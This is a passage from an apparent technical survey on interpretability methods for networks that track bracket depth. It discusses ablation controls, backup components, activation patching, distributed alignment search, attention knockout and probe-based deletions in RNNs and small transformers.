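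The replacement value could also cause some of the damage. Removing the direction sets w·h to 0, which never occurs in normal use if w·h is about −4 for an empty stack and at least 4 for a non-empty one. The bias b would then largely decide the prediction, so the number of positions predicted incorrectly would depend on the bias as well as on the lost information.

Whole-string accuracy makes these effects look larger. With independent errors, 80% accuracy per position would leave only 0.4% of 25-symbol strings entirely right. Losing just one of the six depths is enough to make whole-string accuracy collapse. Suppose the network never allows a round closing bracket but is otherwise perfect. It then gets only strings without round brackets entirely right. With 25 pairs of random types, the chance of such a string is (5/6)^25, or about 1%.

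### Fairer controls

A better random control would be a direction whose removal changes the hidden state h as much as removing the depth direction w does. Removing w moves h by an average squared distance equal to the mean of (w·h)², which is the variance of w·h plus the square of its mean. An experimenter could generate many random directions and keep only those with a similar average squared distance. With mean ablation, only the variance needs to match.

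In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched controls even more strictly in an experiment on attention heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the real set in depth, effect on the output and damage to the task. These sets did not reproduce the original result, which ruled out the size of the disturbance as its cause.

Another useful control is a direction that the output layer uses but that does not track depth. Shuffle-k has no obvious direction of this kind, because its opening brackets are always valid and its closing brackets all depend on depth. We could create one by adding a marker symbol that is valid only in strings that begin with a square bracket. Deleting the marker's direction should also reduce whole-string accuracy to nearly zero, but the predictions that fail would differ from those that fail when we delete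 a depth direction.

Scoring each symbol separately is therefore the most informative change, and it needs no new training. If Singh's direction for round brackets carries only information about round brackets, deleting it should reduce accuracy on round closing brackets but not on the other five types. The same kind of selectivity made the results for units 776 and 988 persuasive. Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* why it can't be taken for granted. In five language models, they found sets of attention heads and other large components that mattered more for a task than random sets of the same size and type. But with one of their two methods for finding these sets, deleting a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting the sets for other tasks.

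Removing only a fraction α of the direction could help distinguish a count from a flag. Suppose w·h equals depth and the output layer allows a closing bracket when w·h is above 0.5. As α increases, the model fails at depth 1 once α passes 0.5, at depth 2 once it passes 0.75, and at depth 4 once it passes 0.875. With a flag, it would fail at all these depths at the same α. Singh swept α, so grouping the errors by depth would give at least a rough answer. Replacing one depth with another, rather than deleting it, would be a clearer test.

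### Backup copies

So far the worry has been that deletion makes a direction look more important than it is. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a network stores depth twice, as a and b, and gives a closing bracket the score

$$a + b - 0.5$$

With both copies intact, the score at depth 1 is 1.5. Setting either copy to zero lowers it to 0.5, which still allows the bracket, and the score at depth 0 remains −0.5. Accuracy therefore stays at 100% when we delete either copy alone, which makes each look unused. But deleting both makes the network wrong wherever a bracket is open. Recording the scores as well as the accuracy would reveal part of the problem, because deleting either copy lowers the score at depth 1 by two-thirds.

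Language models can partly compensate for deleted components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer often had a larger effect on the output and partly compensated for the loss. Gong and colleagues describe a circuit in GPT-2 small in which three attention heads help supply the correct name in a sentence. The intact model's preference for that name over the wrong one is 2.57, and deleting all three heads reduces it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate.

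Ahmad and colleagues argue that such backups don't switch on in response to damage. In four language models, the contributions of most components they tested changed linearly as the experimenters weakened the main signal. Many components were already counteracting that signal, and they counteracted it less as it weakened. The two-copy counter is similar in that its second copy is already active before anyone deletes the first.

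Sharma and colleagues found a near-zero effect when they removed depth from Dyck-(k,m) transformers, but this result calls for caution, partly because backups could have compensated for the loss. Backups are less of a concern in Singh's experiment, where accuracy collapsed, although the network could still contain other copies of depth that the output layer doesn't use. Deleting w earlier in a deeper network might do much less harm, because later layers could rebuild the missing information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

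Deleting several components together can expose backups, depending on which components are chosen. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) ranks the 1,300 units of an LSTM by the damage each causes when deleted alone, then deletes up to ten from the top of the list. A backup that does nothing until the main unit is gone would be near the bottom of that ranking. Gong and colleagues instead delete the main components first, then look for others whose deletion has become more harmful. Their ranking placed a known backup head above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. To do the same for brackets, an experimenter could delete the depth direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and test whether deleting the new direction does more harm now than it would have in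 the intact network.

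## Can a count be moved from one run into another?

An experimenter can also replace a stored depth with a different one instead of deleting it. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies part of the hidden state from one run of a network (the source) into another (the target), then lets the target run continue. Suppose the source run has reached a depth of 7 and the target run a depth of 3. If the copied part holds the count and the network uses it, the target run should now produce seven closing brackets instead of three. Damage to the network is unlikely to produce exactly four extra brackets, because it could cause many other errors.

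In a recurrent network, earlier symbols affect later predictions only through the hidden state. If we copy the whole state from one run into another, the network must therefore continue exactly as the source run would have, whether or not it stores the count as a separate quantity. To show that it does, we have to copy only the count and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

### Distributed alignment search

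Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the hidden state to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to replace brute-force search. DAS assumes that a variable such as the count has its own directions in the hidden state, at right angles to the directions for everything else. These directions may span many neurons. The procedure has six steps.

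1. Write a short program that solves the task, and choose one of its variables, such as the count.
2. Pick a target string, a source string and a position in each. Run the program on both, overwrite the target's count with the source's, and let the program finish. Its output is the counterfactual, meaning the continuation that the network should produce after the same swap.
3. Run the network to the same two positions and save the hidden states. Multiply each state by a rotation matrix Q, which expresses it in new coordinates.
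4. Replace a chosen block of the target's coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network continue from the result.
5. Adjust Q by gradient descent until the network's continuation matches the counterfactual. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Test Q on new pairs of strings.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$h' = Q^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

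where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for the rest. As an example, take a network with two units that stores the count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the phase along (−0.8, 0.6). The phase is 0 while the count is rising and 1 while it is falling.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Source run | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7 | 0 |
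| Target after copying unit 2 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.08 | 2.56 |
| Target after copying the count coordinate | 3.4 | 6.2 | 7 | 1 |

Copying unit 2 from one run into another gives a count between the two runs' original counts and a phase that no normal run produces. Copying along the right direction instead changes the count to 7 without changing the phase.

A depth probe is trained on the true depths, while DAS is trained only on the output that a changed depth should cause. The usual score for DAS is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test swaps after which the network behaves as the program does. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect on the program and the network. In practice, experimenters can test only a sample of these interventions.

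### Repeating a quantity

Grant and colleagues used DAS to study counting in GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Each network read 1 to 20 demonstration symbols and a trigger symbol, then had to produce the same number of response symbols as demonstration symbols, followed by an end marker. The task resembles a^n b^n, and the training data doesn't label the quantity. They held out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 to test generalisation, and trained the networks to over 99% accuracy before analysing them.

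They compared the networks with three programs. The Up-Down program keeps a single Count, which rises with each demonstration symbol and falls with each response, and a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The Up-Up program keeps two totals, a Demo Count and a Response Count, and stops when they are equal. The context-summing program keeps no total. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence, adding +1 for each demonstration symbol and −1 for each response.

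All three programs produce the same output in normal use, so we need interventions to tell them apart. Suppose the target run has read three demonstration symbols, the trigger, and one response, while the source run has read five demonstration symbols.

| Value copied into the target | Program | Responses still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | 2 |
| Count (5) | Up-Down | 5 |
| Demo Count (5) | Up-Up | 4 |
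| Response Count (0) | Up-Up | 3 |

For each variable, Grant and colleagues trained a separate rotation on 10,000 pairs and tested it on 1,000 more. The hidden states had 128 dimensions, and for LSTMs the researchers joined the output and the cell state into one vector. A trial counted as correct only if the network got every remaining response and the end marker right. In the first two columns of results below, three different symbols served as demonstrations and a fourth as the response. In the last two, a single symbol served as both demonstration and response.

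| Variable | GRU, rotation | LSTM, rotation | GRU, one symbol, rotation | GRU, one symbol, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count (Up-Down) | 0.946 | 0.993 | 0.370 | 0.991 |
| Phase (Up-Down) | 0.937 | 0.991 | 0.373 | 0.992 |
| Demo Count (Up-Up) | 0.481 | 0.542 | 0.250 | 0.974 |
| Response Count (Up-Up) | 0.417 | 0.537 | 0.402 | 0.981 |

On the version with separate symbols, the Up-Down program fits both kinds of recurrent network much better than the Up-Up program does. The result is especially useful for GRUs, because plots of their single neurons had shown no clear counter. A two-dimensional projection of one GRU's states is consistent with this result. The state moves along a line while the network reads demonstrations, jumps sideways at the trigger, and travels back along a parallel line during the responses.

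The baseline for these figures is an IIA of about 0.5, not zero, because a swap could score that without separating the count from the rest of the state. The experimenters drew positions at random from both phases, so the two runs were in the same phase in about half of the pairs. In those pairs, copying the entire state would also produce the right answer for the Count. Scores of 0.946 and 0.993 require a swap that also works when the phases differ.

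### The failed neuron transplant

Without DAS, Grant and colleagues had little success moving the count. In their 20-unit LSTM, copying the two neurons that visibly tracked the count gave an IIA of only 0.399, probably lower than copying the whole state would have given. The errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. A single learned coordinate that combined all the units reached 0.826 in the same network.

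So the two neurons followed the count but didn't contain enough of it to change what the network did. Unit 2 in the table of the two-unit network shows how this can happen, since it also rises with the count. The result would be less surprising if the copied values came only from the LSTM's output vector, because the cell state would then have kept the old total.

Even in the 128-unit GRUs, where the swaps succeeded, IIA fell gradually as the numbers grew larger and as the source and target counts moved further apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count variable "graded" and compare it with human number judgements, which show similar effects. They suggest that practice may be part of the cause. A network passes through small counts on the way to every large one, so both the network and the rotation get more training on small counts.

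The rotation alone could produce the second effect. If its direction is tilted by 10 degrees from the true count direction, a swap moves the count only 97% of the way. The error is about 0.12 when the counts differ by 4, which is probably too small to affect the output, but about 0.5 when they differ by 17, enough to make the network stop one symbol early or late. A graded score therefore needn't mean that the network's own counting is graded. Wider GRUs also had higher IIA, perhaps because variables are more likely to lie at right angles when there are more dimensions.

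### One network, two programs

When the same symbol served as demonstration and response, rotations fitted the GRUs badly. Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a general linear map,

$$z = X(h + b)$$

where X is any invertible symmetric matrix and b is a vector. This map can stretch the space and can treat directions as separate even if they aren't at right angles. Suppose that entering the response phase shifts a state along the count direction by as much as two symbols. Swapping that coordinate between phases would give a count that is wrong by two. A linear map can take the shift into account.

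With linear maps, the IIA for the same GRUs rose above 0.95 for every variable of both programs. Grant and colleagues point out that the Count is the difference between the Demo Count and the Response Count. A network that keeps both totals therefore also contains their difference, and a sufficiently flexible map can swap any of the three. The high scores show that we can control the network's output through a count, but they don't show which program the network follows, that is, whether it maintains one total or two.

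A projection of one of these GRUs suggested that it followed neither program. Its state moved in the same direction in both phases, at a pace that depended on the quantity during the responses. The researchers imitated this with a fourth program, Increment-Up, which always counts up to 20 during the responses, in steps of 20 divided by the quantity. After four demonstrations, it takes four steps of 5. Fitting this program with a rotation gave an IIA of only 0.581, while a linear map gave 0.894. Linear maps apparently can't fit every program equally well, but the gap between 0.894 and 0.99 is weak evidence for choosing one program over another.

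Rotations don't always separate the programs either. In the LSTMs trained on the one-symbol task, they reached 0.958 for the Count and 0.860 for the Demo Count.

### Transformers that count again at every step

A transformer has no single state that carries everything forward, so its later predictions may not follow a state copied in from another run. Grant and colleagues tested this in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. At a response symbol, they replaced the first layer's entire output with that from a different run. Later predictions still matched the original run in 96.4% of trials.

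If each position had passed a running count to the next, the swap would have made the network stop at a different point. It didn't, so the network must have obtained the count some other way. The replaced state may still have held a count for its own prediction, without any later position depending on it.

DAS gave a consistent result, with an IIA of 0.127 for swapping the Up-Down Count in these transformers. For the context-summing program, the researchers swapped the value of a single symbol in the embeddings that enter the first layer. For example, a target run with three demonstrations (+1 each) and two responses (−1 each) has a sum of 1. Changing the last response from −1 to +1 raises the sum to 3, so the network should produce three more responses instead of one. Swaps of this kind had an IIA of 0.800.

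The transformers seem to have relied partly on position, which could explain some of the failures. In the standard task, the trigger's position determines the quantity, and these networks used rotary encodings, which let attention depend on the distance between symbols. In another version of the task, each symbol in the demonstration phase had a 20% chance of being a blank that the network should ignore. Position then no longer determined the quantity, and the IIA rose to 0.935. The whole-state swap still left behaviour unchanged in 94.9% of trials.

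The symbol-value test is weaker evidence than the whole-state swap. Changing a response's embedding into a demonstration's is close to editing the input, and a running counter would also add one where it would have subtracted one. Recomputation and a running counter therefore both predict a change of two in this test, whereas the whole-state swap favours recomputation.

A more direct intervention supports it too. Grant and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer without position signals on a simplified task. Its attention output is a weighted average,

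$$\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $v_i$ is what symbol i contributes and $s_i$ is its weight before normalisation. They added the contribution of one extra symbol to the top of this fraction and its weight to the bottom, without changing the input sequence. An extra response should make the network stop sooner, and an extra demonstration should make it stop later. The stopping point moved as predicted in every trial.

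The researchers also argue that shallow transformers have no choice. A running count follows a rule of the form

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i)$$

in which each state depends on the previous state and the current symbol. In a transformer, a layer can read only what the layer below has already computed at earlier positions. The starting state is available before the first attention layer, the first layer can compute $s_1$, the second can compute $s_2$, and so on. For a quantity of 20, the sequence has 41 symbols after the start marker, so updating a count one symbol at a time would take 41 layers. These transformers had two. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can avoid the limit, because it can read the last count back as an input.

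The proof assumes that each layer advances the state by one step. A layer can still compute the depth at every position at once by summing over all the earlier symbols, as the first layer does in the bracket transformer that Yao and colleagues constructed. A shallow transformer can therefore store the depth at each position, even though it can't compute it by repeatedly updating the previous depth.

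### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

A swap can produce exactly the right output without changing the stored count. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third.

The first unit is disconnected, meaning the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the number. We then take the value along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, and copy it from a run with x = 7 into a run with x = 3.

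| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target before the swap | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Target after the swap | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The output is 7, as if the swap had moved the number, but the third unit still holds 3. The difference between the runs came from the disconnected unit, and the swap wrote part of that difference into the dormant unit. DAS could find this direction because its training rewards only the right output.

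Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as one that introduces Mary and John and ends with John giving something to someone. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, first in a feed-forward layer and then in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward layer contributes little to this task. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the swap removed the model's average preference for the right name.

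| Part copied | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

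In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, and copying the whole layer did not produce the effect at all. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones. They conclude that DAS can find real variables, but that its success alone doesn't show that a variable is real.

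Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the obviously correct direction is the third unit alone, but it also has a part that cannot affect the output. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, only 20% of the effect remains, so a swap from 7 into 3 would give 3.8.

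The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as we must to swap the full coordinate along it, the output moves all the way to 7. Swapping along the misleading direction also moves the output to 7, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this small network. Makelov and colleagues describe the division into dormant and disconnected units as artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

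Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the evidence from language models. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts.

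*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) assesses such results by comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. This comparison doesn't require settling what counts as an illusion. If we split a state into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the paper's simplest example, the whole state has an effect of 1, while one direction has an effect of 1.207 and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. Training that rewards larger effects favours directions like the first, even when another direction matches the variable better.

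Tanyel and Ayvaz examined six language models and found 4,630 locations where swapping the whole state had no clear effect of the expected sign. At 4,300 of them, DAS still found a direction in the state with a clear effect. They recommend treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a location only if swapping the whole state also works there.

Grant and colleagues' transformers pass a version of this check. The whole-state swap showed that later positions did not use a running count, and DAS did not produce a spurious one, reaching an IIA of only 0.127. The rotation was evidently not flexible enough to fit every program to every network.

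### Maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that we can align any network with any program that solves the same task, if the map between the network's hidden states and the program's variables can be any invertible function. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has, for each output, some state that produces it. It also assumes that the network solves the task and that its layers can match the order of the program's steps.

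For example, a GRU might have a slightly different hidden state after every prefix of a bracket string. A powerful enough map can identify the prefix from that state and compute its depth. After the swap, the map can return a hidden state that makes the GRU produce the required output, so the swap can succeed even if only the map is counting.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with trainable non-linear maps. They reached an IIA of over 80% with a randomly initialised network on a task of judging whether pairs of inputs are equal, and 100% with untrained language models on the task about names. They also aligned the program with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network,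 which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

The non-linear maps generalised to new sentences, so an ordinary test set wasn't enough to expose them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA fell to a low level.

### When is a high IIA informative?

The best evidence comes from a restricted map that still works on values it has never swapped. A map is more restricted if it is a rotation rather than a general linear map, or if it swaps a smaller subspace. Grant and colleagues normally swapped 16 or 64 dimensions, but when they allowed a linear map to swap only one, the Count still reached 0.944 in GRUs and 0.924 in LSTMs. This restriction also helped separate the programs in the GRUs, where the Demo Count fell to 0.758, but in the LSTMs it was still 0.912. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns the size of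 the subspace. This avoids a manual search, but the experimenter must still judge whether the learned subspace is small enough.

Grant and colleagues held out four quantities to test the networks, but they trained the rotations on swaps of all quantities. The Up-Down program has only 40 combinations of count and phase in this task, which gives 1,600 possible pairings of source and target. With 10,000 training swaps, most test swaps will have repeated a pairing from training. A stricter test would train the rotation on counts up to 10 and use it to move a count of 15. A rotation that only fitted each pairing separately would fail, while one that had found a line along which the count increases in equal steps should succeed.

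As with probes, an untrained network is a useful comparison, and so is a rival program such as Up-Up.

Swapping between two runs with the same count is another simple control, because the output should not change. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) reports that this control failed in a text-to-speech model. Copying a count direction from a run with the same count disturbed the output by a median of 0.246, compared with 0.217 for a different count. The intervention evidently inserted something other than the count, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it.

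A wrong result can also come from combining parts of two runs into a state the network never normally reaches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as setting aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, but the learned split isn't guaranteed to be perfect. Comparing patched states with ordinary states that have the same count and phase would show how far apart they are.

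Experimenters can also vary the size of the change. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) adds multiples of a fitted count direction to a network's activations and measures how the output responds, but it warns that the direction may not isolate the count. In a bracket counter, adding one unit should make the network require one more closing bracket, and adding two units should make it require two more. A direction that merely disrupts the network would not be expected to produce such regular steps.

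## When a transformer closes a bracket, does it use stored depth or look up the open bracket?

A transformer can choose a closing bracket in two ways. It can build a summary of the string, including the depth, in the residual stream at the current position and predict from that. Or an attention head can attend to the most recent unclosed bracket and copy its type.

In Dyck-k, depth alone doesn't determine the type of the closing bracket, but it can help an attention head find the matching open bracket. A network that does this uses both stored depth and lookup.

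### Depth as a search key

The two-layer transformer that Yao and colleagues constructed by hand works this way. Its first layer stores each depth as a vector of length 1, chosen so that two positions match best when their depths are equal. In the second layer, a head at position i gives each position j up to and including its own the score

$$20m^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2\,o_j$$

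where m is the depth limit, $\mathbf{d}$ is the depth vector, n is the length of the string, and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The head attends only to the position with the highest score. Here are the scores at the last symbol of `()[()`, with a depth limit of 10 and n = 5.

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 2002.2 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 1992.2 |
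| 3 | `[` | 1 | 2002.6 |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 1991.4 |
| 5 | `)` | 1 | 2001.0 |

The first term is large enough to exclude every position at a different depth. The other two terms favour opening brackets and later positions, so the head picks the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, here the square one. That bracket is always the top of the stack. If it had already closed, the depth would have dropped below its current value, and only a newer opening bracket could have brought it back, so the head would have picked the newer one instead.

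A transformer trained on a different task may do something similar. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that rearranges Dyck-1 strings drawn as up and down steps. A linear probe recovered the height at each step from the encoder with 84% accuracy, and the paper suggests the decoder uses the height to choose which positions to read.

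A network can also find the matching bracket without computing depth. Another construction by Yao and colleagues does this with one more layer than the depth limit. Each layer matches the innermost remaining pairs and later layers ignore them, so every bracket's partner eventually becomes its nearest unmatched neighbour. A head that attends to the stack top therefore may or may not have used stored depth to find it.

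### Masking one link

An experimenter can test whether a network needs a particular lookup by blocking it, a method that *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) calls attention knockout. The experimenter prevents one position from attending to another, usually by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the network converts scores into weights. The paper's rationale is that only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so anything a prediction needs from elsewhere in the text has to come through attention.

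Knockout has a replacement problem of its own, because attention weights must add up to 1. *WISH* (2026), which uses knockout on models that process images and text, derives what happens to the remaining weights. If the blocked position s had weight $A_s$, the weight on any other position k becomes

$$A'_k = \frac{A_k}{1 - A_s}$$

Suppose a head puts 98% of its attention on the stack top and 1% on each of two other brackets. If we block the stack top, the other two get 50% each. The head then outputs a full-strength mixture of the wrong brackets, so the network receives false information in addition to losing the right information.

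### Depth deleted, link masked

In 2026, Sharma and colleagues compared deletion and knockout in the same networks. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20,10), using 10,000 strings and hidden states of 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. They also trained 64-dimensional networks on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and depth limits of up to 18, using 200,000 strings per language.

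The main score is long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The original networks scored between 98.2% and 100%.

Attention concentrated on the stack top only in the second layer, while first-layer attention was spread broadly over the string. The next table covers the harder languages, and its last column gives the accuracy of guessing the bracket type at random.

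| Language | R² of depth probe | Attention on stack top | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, link to stack top masked | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.887 | 98.6% | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.846 | 98.3% | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.711 | 99.0% | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.716 | 98.3% | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Masking the link to the stack top lowered accuracy by an average of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it almost exactly at chance level. A network with even a partial backup would have stayed above chance, so these networks had no other way to find the bracket's type.

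Masking a random link had an effect of only 0.014. This is a weak comparison, because a typical link to a position other than the stack top carries about 0.02% of the attention, and removing it hardly changes the head's output. If the random choice sometimes fell on the stack top itself, that would explain most of the 0.014, since the strings had roughly 60 to 80 positions to choose from.

Deleting depth, by contrast, had no effect on performance in the harder languages. In the original 64-dimensional network, the depth probe fit loosely, with a correlation of 0.67. Its typical error was about 0.8 of a bracket on strings whose depth had a standard deviation of about 1, so rounding its prediction would give the wrong depth about half the time. Depth was easier to read in the harder languages, which makes the lack of effect there more interesting.

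Sharma and colleagues also deleted the directions used by their tree-distance probe. They compared each deletion with deleting the same number of random directions from the 64-dimensional network.

| Directions removed | Drop in accuracy, distance directions | Drop in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
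| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The distance directions did less damage than random ones every time, although the results varied a lot between runs. The probe had apparently found a part of the hidden state that the output layer hardly uses.

But deleting a direction can also be harmless because the hidden states vary very little along it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) measures this variation and doesn't interpret single-direction deletions where it is less than three times the variation along a random direction. The same check on the distance directions would show whether the deletion removed much. The check matters here because the distance probe fitted so badly that it may not have found distance at all.

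### Longer and deeper strings

The evidence for the stack top over depth looks even stronger on strings that are longer or more deeply nested than those used to fit the probes. Sharma and colleagues fitted depth probes to strings of up to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of at least 128. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.18. When they fitted the probes to strings nested at most four deep and tested them on strings at least eight deep, it fell to 0.38. In both tests, second-layer attention to the stack top stayed close to perfect, and the networks' own accuracy never dropped below 99.4%.

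The network could still be using depth on long strings, even though its predictions stay accurate while depth becomes hard to read. The 128-symbol strings seem to have been new only to the probes, since the network was trained on strings of up to 512 symbols. If the network stored depth divided by length, for example, it would still be tracking depth on long strings, but a probe fitted to short ones would misread the scale. The attention measurement can't fail in this way because it has no fitted weights. The stack-top probe does have fitted weights, but it transferred without errors.

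### Which layer did the deletion change?

Deleting depth had no effect, but this result depends on where in the network the deletion happened. Sharma and colleagues probed hidden states from the final block, and they describe the random deletions as "in the same layer". The depth deletion therefore most likely acted on the final hidden state too. By then the second layer has already found the stack top and copied its type, and only the output layer remains.

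Deleting depth from the final state can't affect the lookup, which happens earlier. Even a network that worked exactly like the construction of Yao and colleagues, with depth as its search key, would still choose the same closing bracket after the deletion. The experiment shows that the output layer doesn't need the deleted depth direction to choose the bracket type, but it doesn't test whether the attention head needed depth to find the open bracket.

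Another of their deletions suggests that the method also misses information the network must be using. They removed the direction their stack-top probe used in the residual stream, and accuracy fell far less than it did with knockout. They took this as evidence that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the final hidden state, so that state must contain the bracket type for the network to predict it. More likely, the deletion left much of the type information in place, since 20 types probably take up many directions. Since deleting a variable the output layer certainly uses had little effect, the lack of effect from deleting depth is weak evidence that depth is unused.

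Jiang shows that information can easily survive this kind of deletion. Jiang trained four-layer transformers to output the depth of Dyck-2 strings, and a probe read the depth from the first layer with 100% accuracy. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe fitted to what remained also scored 100%.

After repeated deletions had removed 32 of the layer's 128 directions, the network lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% when 32 random directions were removed. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still read depth with 31% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. These networks had to use depth because it was their output, so the result doesn't show that Dyck-(k,m) transformers use it. But it shows why we should fit a new probe after a deletion before concluding that the network didn't need the deleted variable.

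### Deleting directions from queries and keys

An appendix by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to testing the lookup. An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query, made from the hidden state at the current position, with keys made from the hidden states at each earlier position. Sharma and colleagues worked out which directions in the second layer's queries and keys the probed directions map to, removed them, and recomputed the attention weights.

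Attention to the stack top started at about 0.98. Removing 8 dimensions reduced it by 0.778, removing 16 by 0.816 and removing 32 by 0.890, which left only a tenth to a fifth of the attention on the correct bracket. Removing the dimensions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large falls. Keeping only these dimensions was harmful too, so the lookup also relies on other information.

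Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention probably uses the decodable geometry. This considerably qualifies the main finding that depth and distance are decodable but not causally used. Deleting depth and distance after attention looks up the open bracket changes little, but deleting related directions during the lookup disrupts it.

Still, the result doesn't show that the search key is depth. A ridge probe for depth has only one direction, so a subspace of 8 to 32 dimensions must come mostly or entirely from another probe, probably the one for tree distance. There is also no reported comparison with random directions, which is a serious gap because removing 8 random directions from the residual stream cut accuracy by 0.485. And if the directions came from probes on the final block, they describe a different hidden state from the one used to compute the second layer's queries and keys.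 Jiang warns about this kind of mismatch, where the probe reads one vector and the intervention changes another.

A more direct test would change the stored depth between the two layers. In a network that searches by depth, lowering it by one at the current position should move attention one bracket down the stack. After `([`, for example, the network should predict `)` instead of `]`.

### What the accuracy score leaves out

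Long-distance accuracy understates how much depth matters for the task as a whole. It measures only whether the network predicts the right type of bracket when the string closes one. Depth matters for other predictions: whether the string may close a bracket or end, and whether it has reached the depth limit and must close a bracket.

A network could lose track of the depth limit without any effect on its score. Suppose it then always gives the correct closing bracket a 50% probability and divides the rest equally among the 20 opening brackets, at 2.5% each. At depth 10 in Dyck-(20,10), every opening bracket is illegal, so half of the probability goes to impossible symbols. The prediction still counts as right because the correct closing bracket is the most likely symbol.

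Measuring the probability of illegal opening brackets at the depth limit would reveal this error. The output has to depend on the depth itself only at this limit. The end of the string is a less reliable test of whether a network uses depth, because the network can also detect an empty stack by lookup. In the construction of Yao and colleagues, the head attends to a special start symbol when no bracket is open, which signals that the string may end.

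### When patching must succeed

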